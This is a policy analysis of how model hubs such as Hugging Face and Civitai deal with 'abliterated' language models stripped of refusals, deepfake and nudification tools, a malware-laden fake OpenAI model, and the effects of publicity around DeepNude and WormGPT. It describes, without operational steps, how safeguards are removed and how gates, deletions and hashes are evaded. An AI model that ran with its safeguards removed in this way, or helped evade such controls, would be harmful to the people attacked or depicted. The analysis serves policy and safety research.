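A hub has options besides deleting a model or leaving it alone. In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Hugging Face listed warnings, documentation, steering users towards safer models, gating and removal. It can also disable downloads while leaving the page up, or close the uploader's account.

| Step | What changes for visitors | Whom it is likely to stop |
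|---|---|---|
| Label the model | They see a warning | People who did not know about the danger |
| Gate the model | They must log in, accept conditions or ask for approval | People who want to stay anonymous; with real vetting, also people without a good reason |
| Disable downloads | They can read the page but not get the file | Anyone who does not look for another copy |
| Delete the page | They no longer find the model in a search or through old links | The same people, and those who would have come across it by chance |
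| Ban the account | They see nothing new from that uploader | The uploader, until he or she opens another account |

A developer's login requirement for downloading a model is easy to get around. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered language models on Hugging Face, points out that people who re-upload a model don't have to keep the requirement, so others can download the copy without leaving a record. Hugging Face also acknowledged that when people share a model by torrent, updates and removals often depend on reaching them some other way.

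Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, but the report opens a public discussion, according to *Moderation*, a page of the site's user documentation. That works well for a broken file or a licence dispute. If the model can break into hospital servers, though, a public report can alert attackers to it before the moderators act.

### What Hugging Face forbids

According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, Hugging Face's April 2025 content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. The policy also forbids all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content "created without explicit consent". Another clause, which ConductAtlas lists as a rule for Australian users, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual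 exploitation or pro-terror material. If someone violates the policy, Hugging Face can remove or disable the content and suspend or close the account.

These rules leave it unclear whether unrestricted derivatives are allowed. A derivative that never refuses will write malicious code on request, but it will also answer harmless questions that the original model refused. Its uploader can truthfully say they did not design it for break-ins. If Hugging Face instead applied the words "generate malicious code" to any model capable of it, it would have to ban many ordinary programming models too.

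The policy has a similar gap for images. It forbids certain sexual content, but a model that can imitate an actress is not itself a sexual image, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids models of real people.

### Counting unrestricted derivatives

The number of unrestricted derivatives on Hugging Face has grown quickly, but the published counts use different methods. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from about May 2026, gives the longest comparison, with the count rising from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more than 6,500 for July 2026.

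| Date | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | "Abliterated" models; WXXI News does not explain the method |
| About May 2026 | Over 6,000 | The same |
| October 2025 | 8,608 | Pages matching any of 18 search terms in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, limited to models that generate text |
| July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models tagged with any of three labels for removed safeguards; Stokel-Walker does not say who counted |

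The counts from October 2025 and July 2026 don't show that the number fell, because they used different methods. The October 2025 count is larger, but it used a much broader list of terms, including "roleplay" and "unlock", which also appear on models that nobody altered to answer harmful requests. The search that CBS News reported used only the word "abliterated" and still found more than 8,000 models, possibly because a search also picks up names and descriptions. The tenfold increase since 2024 is probably roughly right, since it comes from one source that presumably counted the same way both times.

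All of these figures are counts of pages, not distinct models. More than half of the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* use a file format suited to home computers, and uploaders often publish one model in several formats and sizes. If each version has its own page, a single derivative can add five or ten to the total. The counts also miss any derivative with an uninformative name.

The labels mostly match what the models do. In the study, 20 representative modified models complied with an average of 80.0 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Some versions with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions five times their size.

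The top 5 percent of uploaders provided over 60 percent of the downloads, so a hub could affect most of the traffic by acting against relatively few accounts. The effect might not last, because other people could upload the same files again.

People could also review this many models. At one hour each, 6,500 models would take four people about a year. If the figures from WXXI News are comparable, uploaders have been adding roughly 200 to 300 a month, which would take about two more reviewers. Testing the largest models would also require expensive machines. A hub the size of Hugging Face could afford the reviewers and machines, but the reviewers would need a rule for deciding which models to remove.

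### The removal of October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The uploader had included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in the derivative's name. ConductAtlas recorded no change to Hugging Face's content policy between late August and late October, so Hugging Face was probably applying its existing ban on content designed for unauthorised access.

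Five weeks later, the same uploader was offering another unrestricted derivative of GLM-5.3, Stokel-Walker found. Visitors could download it after accepting conditions. In the uploader's own tests, it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The uploader also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, a later model in Moonshot's series. Hugging Face had therefore deleted one page but left the account open.

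The simplest explanation is that Hugging Face judged the model by its advertising. If so, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a blander name, and an attacker loses very little. But that does not explain why another account's GLM-5.3 derivative was still on the hub. Its description said "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint about one page without looking for others like it. It did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed the one model and not the rest.

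Even if Hugging Face deleted every unrestricted derivative of GLM-5.3, people could make new ones from the original. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now remove a model's safeguards. That can be true only of small models, since a laptop cannot run one the size of GLM-5.2. Deleting ready-made derivatives should therefore make more difference for the largest models, which fewer people can alter themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he saw that as different from handing the finished product to everyone.

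### Models of real people

Civitai carried out a much larger removal in 2025. In May, under pressure from payment processors, it announced a ban on models made to imitate real people. Most of these models depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had found that people used them to make pornography without the women's consent. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models.

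Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models, and users saved them during that time. Hundreds joined a channel on the chat service Discord to find and share copies, and some passed around a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

The archivists hid the copies behind names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. They also built a website where a visitor could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy. Civitai's ban therefore made the models harder to find mainly for people who didn't know about the website. The known copies amounted to about a tenth of the deleted models, though others may have survived elsewhere. Nobody counted how many would-be users gave up.

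Hugging Face was still hosting the copies more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company later removed some of the tools that journalists had identified, but in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained. One user offered more than a dozen for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress.

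These tools are small files that adjust an image generator to depict a particular person. Their filenames showed that they were meant for a model people mainly use to make pornography, so their purpose was much easier to recognise than that of a file called "Test model". Most of the accounts from Transformer's 2025 investigation also still existed, although Hugging Face had deleted some or all of their content. As with the GLM-5.3 derivative, the company seems to have removed particular pages without systematically searching for similar ones.

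### Why malicious code is easier to remove

Hugging Face has a more settled procedure for files that can harm the people who download them. The security company Protect AI scans models on the hub for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

In spring 2026, a fake OpenAI model still reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list before Hugging Face disabled access to it. OpenAI had released the real model, Privacy Filter, in April as an open-weight model that finds personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone copied its description almost word for word onto a page with a similar name and added a script that stole passwords, cryptocurrency and other data from Windows computers. The page had about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours.

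The attackers had probably inflated the download figure to make the page look trustworthy, so it is a poor estimate of the number of victims. Hugging Face's policy prohibits incentivising the manipulation of such figures, as ConductAtlas records, but the trending list still helped the attackers. The script fetched the harmful program from another website, so a scanner could not find that program among the files on the hub. HiddenLayer, a security company that analysed the attack, found six more pages with a similar script, all from one other account.

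A moderator can settle a case like this by reading or running the code. If a supposed privacy tool sends the user's passwords to a stranger, no research purpose or choice of wording makes it acceptable. The victims are the hub's own users, who have a strong reason to report the file. An attacker can upload the file again but has to find new people to deceive each time.

None of this applies to an unrestricted derivative. Running it shows that it answers harmful requests, but not whether the next person to download it will be a criminal or a security researcher. The people who want it know what it does, so they won't complain, and some will keep copies in case the hub deletes it. In its comments to the US agency, Hugging Face drew a similar line between AI systems designed specifically for harm, which it compared to malicious software, and systems with both good and bad uses. That distinction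 works well at the extremes but is hard to apply to a model with its refusals removed, because the same alteration is useful to both criminals and security researchers.

A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Civitai's rule, "No models of real people", requires a moderator to recognise a face or a name but not to guess anyone's intentions. It also bans some harmless work. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might have used them for satire. A hub could similarly ban any language model whose uploader reports removing its refusals. This would be easy to enforce against uploaders who label their models honestly, but it would encourage others to drop the label, which currently helps researchers count these models and network administrators block them.

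### Cooperation between hubs

A shared list of removed models could have made it harder to repost the models Civitai banned. Civitai identifies each file by an exact hash, and Wagner and Cetinic had collected the hashes of the deleted models. A journalist used their spreadsheet and the archivists' website to find thousands of copies on Hugging Face, despite the misleading names. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find the copies or block them during upload. The archivists could then have altered each file slightly to change its hash, but they would have had to alter thousands of files and update their index.

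404 Media got the list from the researchers, and its report doesn't mention the two companies sharing information. A list would also have been of limited use because the companies had different rules. Civitai had banned all models of real people and Hugging Face had not, so Hugging Face would have learned from a match only that another company disapproved of the file. Hubs could cooperate more easily on malicious code and child sexual abuse, where they already have similar rules.

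Hubs under different governments are less likely to agree on what to remove. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub. A Chinese hub might therefore remove a derivative for political as well as safety reasons, even if Hugging Face allows it, and people could turn to either hub for models the other has deleted. The study describes Hugging Face as by far the most important source of unrestricted language models, so for now its decisions affect more users than any other hub's.

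Hugging Face operates in both the United States and France, and officials in both have put pressure on it. In a July 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how it had responded to reports of sexual deepfakes. In the same week, the French high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

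### Checks at hosting companies

Hosting companies can check their customers and screen each request, which a hub that only distributes files cannot do. In its comments to the US agency, Hugging Face warned that users can easily get around content filters and that mistaken blocks can shut out honest researchers.

Hugging Face is a host as well as a hub, because its Spaces feature lets people try models and other AI tools in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the watchdog AI Forensics, tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces. Seven of them undressed a clothed woman in a photograph when given a six-word request. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3 percent showed evidence of checking the images they produced, and none screened the requests or photographs that users supplied.

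AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and recorded what people asked for. Of the requests, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7 percent of the sexual requests involved a minor, according to Hassan's letter. The figures come from a few test pages and may not apply to all of Hugging Face, but they show that a tool can receive such requests even when it isn't advertised for them.

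Hugging Face reportedly responded that it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform, and acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards. This limit is plausible for a platform that runs software from many independent developers. But the operator of a single Space can see and check requests, as AI Forensics did on its own pages. Hugging Face could therefore require such checks before a Space can appear among its most popular tools.

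In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note on non-consensual intimate imagery, Bouchaud and Faddoul of AI Forensics explain that a program filtering for these images has to check whether the person in a tool's output is still recognisable as the person in the original photograph. It can't flag every explicit picture, because adults may consent to them. A hub could run this test before listing a tool, without waiting for users to submit pictures of real victims.

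Few hosting companies offered unrestricted language models in October 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts. A year later, one company's whole business was providing such models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes its service, which offers models including a version of GLM-5.3 through a browser or a direct connection to other software. The company was working on ways to prevent violent uses but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. It also offered a filter that customers could configure themselves.

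One company willing to host the model can largely undo the other companies' refusals, because a customer needs only one host. But a host is easier to regulate than thousands of people with private copies, since it has a known owner and takes payments. Someone with enough money and skill can do without a host by renting machines and installing the weights, but they first need a copy from a hub or another source.

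### The case for hosting unrestricted models

Hugging Face's security team relied on GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). This supports keeping capable open-weight models available, but it is weaker support for hosting unrestricted derivatives, because the team got the help it needed from a model that nobody had reported as altered.

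Other defenders do want models that never refuse. Schwartz said they can help catch criminals and support security research, and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Security companies disagree about how necessary these models are. According to SC Media, some use them to imitate attackers when testing a client's defences, while others prefer to adapt an existing model themselves. Large companies can do either, but a small security team may depend on a ready-made download.

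Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a program for removing safeguards, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few large companies deciding which questions people may ask. He told NPR that if hubs deleted unrestricted models, powerful people would still have them and everyone else would not. His argument is strongest for information that is already easy to find. It is weaker for a model that writes working attacks, because the people those attacks harm have no say in whether someone uses the model. Weidmann is preparing to keep his program available if hubs start deleting the models it produces.

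Hubs could try to serve defenders by gating unrestricted models instead of deleting them. A click to accept conditions, like the one on the remaining GLM-5.3 derivative, does not distinguish a hospital's security team from the people attacking it. Hugging Face concluded in 2022 that no gate could ensure people used GPT-4chan only for research. A hub could at least check that applicants work for a known security company or university, but this would exclude independent researchers and would fail as soon as one approved user shared the file.

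## What measurements show about publicity and misuse

Whether a public warning about a model does more good than harm depends largely on how many attackers the warning attracts. Researchers have not measured this for a released AI model, but they have counted attacks before and after the disclosure of software flaws, and they have tracked what people did when a government suddenly blocked a popular website. Two AI tools, DeepNude and WormGPT, became famous because journalists and security companies reported how dangerous they were.

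A warning can reveal that a dangerous capability exists, which model has it, or how to exploit it. Naming the model saves attackers from searching for it, and publishing instructions for an attack also saves them most of the skilled work. Findings about the effects of one kind of disclosure may therefore not apply well to another.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

The largest measured effect comes from two researchers at the antivirus company Symantec. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them publicly, using records from 11 million computers. Their method had four steps:

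1. They listed disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows programs, along with the malicious software known to exploit each one.
2. From Symantec's records of virus detections, they collected the hashes of the malicious files.
3. They looked for those hashes in a log of programs that customers had downloaded since February 2008. The log included every program, whether or not anyone knew at the time that it was malicious.
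4. If a customer had downloaded one of the files before the flaw's disclosure date, attackers must already have known about the flaw.

A study of 11 million computers found 18 software flaws that attackers had used before the flaws were disclosed, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Attacks using 15 of the 18 had each reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose to between 2 and 100,000 times its earlier level.

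Part of this rise comes from a change in what the researchers counted. Before disclosure they counted downloads of programs, and afterwards they counted antivirus detections, which also included infected documents such as PDFs. Suppose attackers send out 1,000 infected files a week both before and after disclosure, and only ten of these are programs. The researchers would count ten attacks a week before disclosure and as many as 1,000 afterwards, a rise of up to a hundredfold.

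Another of their results avoids this problem because it counts only exploits detected after disclosure. Of the flaws that attackers eventually exploited, 42 percent had an exploit detected within 30 days after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras concluded that criminals watch closely for new disclosures. Attackers are probably faster now, because turning a patch into a working attack takes only hours.

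More attacks do not necessarily mean more harm, because many attacks that antivirus software blocks may do less damage than one that it misses. Before disclosure, antivirus software did not recognise these attacks and no patch existed. Afterwards, up-to-date antivirus software could usually detect them, and Symantec's product had recognised every attack in the later count.

Keeping these 18 flaws secret would not have protected their first victims, because the attackers already knew about them. It might have protected others for a while. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), an article about research by the RAND Corporation, notes that such flaws can go undetected for years. Similarly, a few skilled groups could quietly use a dangerous open-weight model until a warning draws in many others.

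### Disclosure also speeds up repairs

Disclosing software flaws puts pressure on software makers to patch them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, with records from the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made software makers 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

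Direct contact also seemed to help. Software makers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC handled, and Arora and colleagues suggested that the centre's closer ties with the companies might be the reason. A public warning combined with a private call to the right person may therefore work better than either alone.

The size of the effect is disputed. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the group's data for 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that public disclosure makes companies patch faster. A simple plot can mislead if the flaws that became public differed from those reported to companies privately, for example in severity. The data also predate the standard use of 90-day deadlines, and a company that already faces a deadline may have less reason to speed up when a flaw becomes public.

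These results apply to an open-weight model only if the warning reaches someone who can repair something. Makers of the software it attacks can patch their products only if they know which flaws the model finds. A warning that only names the model may therefore attract attackers without giving software makers anything specific to fix.

### China's block of Instagram

Removing something can also draw attention to it, as the Digg revolt suggested. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, measured such an effect after China suddenly blocked Instagram in late September 2014. Using records of millions of user actions, they found that many people installed a VPN, a program that gets around a block by sending traffic through a computer elsewhere.

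According to a summary of the study's figures by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th place among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. The number of new Twitter accounts created that day rose by more than 600 percent, because a VPN that restored Instagram also opened sites China had blocked long before. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that users on one forum were at times posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

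The block still reduced the use of Instagram itself. About 53 percent of previously active users kept their access, and the rest lost it or gave up. But in getting around the block, millions of people learned to reach everything else the censors had blocked. Hobbs and Roberts attribute this mainly to habit. People wanted to go on using an app that was part of their day, whereas many of Digg's users were reposting a number in protest.

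Removing a model that thousands of people use every day could have a similar effect. Some would learn to use torrents or a less strict hub, where they would also find unrestricted derivatives they hadn't been looking for. Civitai's ban led hundreds of people to join a channel for sharing deleted models. Fewer people rely on a model in the first hours after its release, which is a reason for hubs to remove it early even though some copies will survive.

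Part of the increase in Twitter accounts may have come from people joining to read about the mass protests in Hong Kong, which coincided with the block. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that a crisis can itself lead people to seek out blocked information. The protests are a less convincing explanation for the VPN tutorials, which users posted to a forum about Instagram.

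Less conspicuous restrictions seem to provoke less resistance. Margaret Roberts, one of the study's two authors, told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that most internet users are impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach, which she calls friction, can greatly change what they read. Before the Instagram block, only about 0.026 percent of Chinese internet users were on Twitter, although anyone with a VPN could have used it.

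That figure fits her argument but does not measure the effect of friction. Many people in China would have ignored Twitter even if it had been freely available, because they had Chinese alternatives. In an article for the Open Technology Fund, Roberts acknowledged that friction fails when people are motivated enough to spend time and effort evading a block, as the Instagram users were.

### DeepNude

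DeepNude was an app that used AI to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its anonymous creators had been selling it for a few months and said they sold only a few copies a month. On 26 June 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported on the app, and other media followed. The News Minute's *DeepNude app, which created fake nude pics of women, pulled down* reports that the app surged in popularity that day. So many people visited the site that downloads failed, and the creators took it offline, saying their servers needed reinforcement.

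The next day they withdrew the app for good, according to Cole's (2019) Motherboard article, *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes their explanation that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". But they had sold a $50 version for months, and the app had few other uses, so they more likely withdrew it because of the criticism and sudden traffic than because of a new insight into the risk.

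There is no reliable count of the people who downloaded DeepNude. The newsletter article *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI* gives a figure of more than 500,000, but this may come from a misreading of the creators' statement, reported by The Quint, that misuse was too likely "if 500,000 people use it". The number of visitors also would not measure how many people intended to use the app, since some visitors were probably reporters, critics or curious people.

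DeepNude's creators correctly predicted that copies of the app would spread. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) quotes a campaign group, CCRI, which wished there were "a way to disable all the versions out there". Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site in mid-July. The same article described a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a fake nude of herself on a sex forum, and it linked such images to the app. It is unclear whether the person who made the picture had learned of DeepNude from the press.

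DeepNude is the clearest AI example of an attention hazard, because demand had been low for months and jumped within hours of the first article. The app needed only one click, so anyone who learned its name could use it. But the publicity also ended official sales, which might otherwise have continued for years. Journalists who expose an open-weight model bring it the same attention, but the developer cannot end the supply.

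### WormGPT

WormGPT was a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023. Its creator said he built it on GPT-J, the open-weight model that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. According to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, the seller began advertising it on a hacking forum on 28 June, at prices from about $100 for a month to $5,000 for a private installation.

In July the security company SlashNext tested WormGPT by asking it for an e-mail that would pressure an employee into paying a false invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Another security company, SOCRadar, counted more than a hundred media outlets that then covered WormGPT. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs identified WormGPT's programmer on his site, Krebs on Security (2023). The programmer told Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid for the service, and said he had begun to block requests about ransomware and several other crimes.

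Sales stopped the same day, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro. Outpost24 dates the announcement to the following day. The seller blamed media attention, but the timing suggests that he may have been more worried about losing his anonymity. If so, publicity about the seller stopped sales after weeks of publicity about the tool had failed to do so.

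Criminals lost little from the closure. In his farewell message, the seller pointed out that anyone could get similar results by using GPT-J itself or by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. Someone offered to buy the project moments after he closed it. On 9 August another seller advertised a $10 alternative called Evil-GPT, which apparently just passed its customers' requests to OpenAI.

Other sellers have since reused the name WormGPT. A version that appeared in October 2024 had about 7,500 subscribers, according to Information Security Buzz, compared with 200 paying customers for the original. The figures are not equivalent because subscribers to a chat service may have paid nothing. CyberScoop reported that researchers at Cato Networks had traced two versions to Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok, models with no connection to the original. Unit 42, the research group of the security company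 Palo Alto Networks, described a later service called WormGPT 4 and argued that the original had created a brand and a demand for such tools.

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime and so benefit from alarm about it. Academic researchers found much less cause for concern. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They never found more than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time. They also read a sample of 3,202 threads, in which many people asked for free access to such tools but almost nobody described using them successfully. Discussion of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024.

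Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful criminals may keep their methods to themselves, but argue that sellers would have advertised real gains and users would have boasted about them. On this evidence, the publicity made WormGPT famous and inspired imitations but did not enable many attacks. However, GPT-J dates from 2021 and was weak even by 2023 standards. Publicity for a model that can find and exploit software flaws could have more serious effects, because the people it attracts would get an effective tool.

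### The al-Qaeda memo

Attackers rarely explain what drew them to a weapon, but Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, did so in an April 1999 memo to a colleague about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that they had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easily someone could make them. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled the city in late 2001, and The Wall Street Journal reported on the computer's contents.

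Zawahiri's memo was private, so he had no obvious reason to mislead the public about what prompted his interest. But it is one man's recollection, and he may have stressed the enemy's fear to win his colleague's support. Al-Qaeda did explore such weapons, but it is not known to have carried out a biological attack. The memo is good evidence that general warnings can interest a terrorist in a method, but it provides no evidence that they help him succeed with it.

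### What the warnings revealed

| Case | What the public learned | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of software flaws | That the flaw existed, which program had it and often enough detail to build an attack | More detected attacks; probably faster patches |
| DeepNude | That the app existed and what it was called; using it required no skill | An overloaded website; no reliable count of users |
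| WormGPT | That the chatbot existed, what it was called and which model it used | Imitators; few signs of successful use |
| Western warnings about biological weapons | That the danger existed | One terrorist leader's stated interest |

The best measurements are of software advisories, the most revealing kind of warning. These advisories usually identify the faulty program, and the patch often shows attackers how to exploit it. An advisory that names an open-weight model but leaves out the method would give attackers less help, so the figures from Symantec are a poor estimate of its effect. The public warnings about GLM-5.3 in 2026, and the downloads that followed them, are a closer comparison.

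How much a general warning reveals depends on what attackers already know. By 2026, few criminals needed an official warning to learn that AI models can help with hacking. A warning about an unfamiliar use could reveal much more, particularly to someone who, like Zawahiri, already wanted to cause harm but had not thought of that method.

### Serious dangers attract both warnings and attackers

Even a careful count of attacks can make warnings look more harmful than they are, because people tend to warn about the most serious dangers, which attackers are more likely to exploit anyway. Suppose there are 100 serious flaws and 100 minor ones, and attackers exploit 80 percent of the serious flaws and 10 percent of the minor ones regardless of what anyone publishes. A government warns about 90 of the serious flaws and 10 of the minor ones. Attackers will then exploit 73 of the 100 flaws it warned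 about and 17 of the other 100, so the warnings will appear to have quadrupled the risk even though they had no effect.

Bilge and Dumitras avoided this problem by comparing the same flaw before and after its disclosure, but this method leaves questions about timing. Attackers who expect a disclosure may hurry to use a flaw before defenders can patch it. In 2011, for example, the file used to break into the security company RSA went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited was disclosed. A growing number of attacks can also lead defenders to find and disclose a flaw.

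It is easier to attribute the jump in DeepNude's traffic to publicity, because nothing else is known to have changed that day. This would be much harder for a new open-weight model, which attracts downloads as soon as its developer announces impressive test results. To tell whether a warning caused a rise in downloads, researchers would need to compare them with downloads of a similar model, released at about the same time, that nobody had warned about.

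## What usage records show about safer successors

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that developers halt downloads of a harmful model and release a safer version to make the old one obsolete sooner. If enough users switch, programmers have less reason to write tools for the old model, and hosting companies may drop it because too few customers pay for it. Copies of the old model still exist, but they become harder to use.

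Ordinary users choose a model for its quality, price and convenience, so they may switch to a better successor. Someone who wants to make fake nudes or break into a network prefers the old model because it lacks the new one's safeguards. Total use could therefore fall sharply while the most harmful use continues. Some casual misusers may switch anyway, since they use whatever the popular programs offer. But if they can easily remove the successor's safeguards, its release gives them a stronger tool.

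### Stable Diffusion 2

The clearest test came in November 2022, when Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had responded to criticism of earlier versions by making it harder to generate pornography and pictures of celebrities.

To limit pornography, Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The data came from LAION-5B, in which Stanford later found abuse images. A classifier estimated the probability that each image was unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1, so the filter excluded images with an estimated probability above 10 percent. A model that can generate both children and pornography can combine them. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users that the company had to stop the model from generating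 one or the other.

Many users were angry. A moderator of the Unstable Diffusion community complained that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything, The Decoder reported. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reported that people were angriest about no longer being able to imitate famous artists' styles by using their names. Stability AI had changed the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's words, and said it had not removed the artists' pictures. Because the company changed the filter and the encoder together, the backlash doesn't show how many people would have rejected a model that was safer but otherwise as good.

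Mostaque also told critics that they could train the model further on the missing content. Creative Bloq quoted a user who reassured others that they would be able to generate images of naked celebrities "soon". The filter therefore mainly affected people who used the model without modifying it.

Stability AI relaxed the filter almost at once, releasing version 2.1 on 7 December. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) describes this version as having "less restrictive dataset filtering". Stability AI trained the existing model further with the threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*. A beach photograph scoring 0.3 would have failed the first filter and passed the second, as would a good deal of mild nudity. The company credited the original dataset with better pictures of buildings, interiors,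 wildlife and landscapes, which don't need to include people. The strict filter had probably removed many harmless photographs of people along with the pornography.

### How long the old version stayed in use

Version 2 never became as popular as version 1.5. Runway's page for version 1.5 had about 11,200 likes in August 2024, just before Runway deleted it. Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* page had about 3,850 that October. Likes accumulate over the years, so they measure past popularity better than current use.

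Download counts are more current. The figures below come from Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a list of models on its hub, as of March 2026. The hub's model pages label such counts as downloads in the last month.

| Model | Year of release | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | 396,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, main re-upload | 2022 | 1,510,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, archive copy | 2022 | 163,000 |
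| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 1,780,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | 6,760 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 86,500 |

More than three years after version 2 came out, the copies of versions 1.4 and 1.5 in the table had about 2.07 million downloads combined, more than any of the successors. The list has no figure for version 2, but an older list, Hugging Face's *Text-to-Image History*, shows about 310,000 downloads for it in or before May 2025, when Stable Diffusion XL had 4.11 million. Stable Diffusion XL therefore attracted a large share of users, but the latest successor in the table, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, did not. It had fallen to 43,100 downloads by July 2026, according to *Diffusion*, a list by the user xychen0335. It is much larger than version 1.5, so fewer people can run it at home.

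Habit and existing software help explain why version 1.5 lasted. People had built thousands of add-ons for it, which generally don't work with version 2 because that version uses a new text encoder. Many programs also downloaded version 1.5 automatically. According to a dataset on Hugging Face, Comfy Org, which makes a program for running image models, created its archive copy on 29 August 2024, the day Runway deleted the original. Its users could therefore keep using version 1.5.

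Automatic downloads also make the counts hard to interpret. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01 percent of the total, accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. A few default settings in widely used programs could therefore shift a large share of downloads, and persuading the makers of those programs to change those defaults may work better than appealing to individual users.

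None of these counts separate harmless pictures from abusive ones, so the best evidence about misusers is indirect. In December 2023, a year after version 2 came out, Stanford still described an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. People who wanted what Stability AI had filtered out had apparently kept using the early version.

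### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Stable Diffusion 2 could relearn pornography because pictures to train it on are easy to find. Filtering a model's training data should stay effective for longer if the removed material is scarce. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons.

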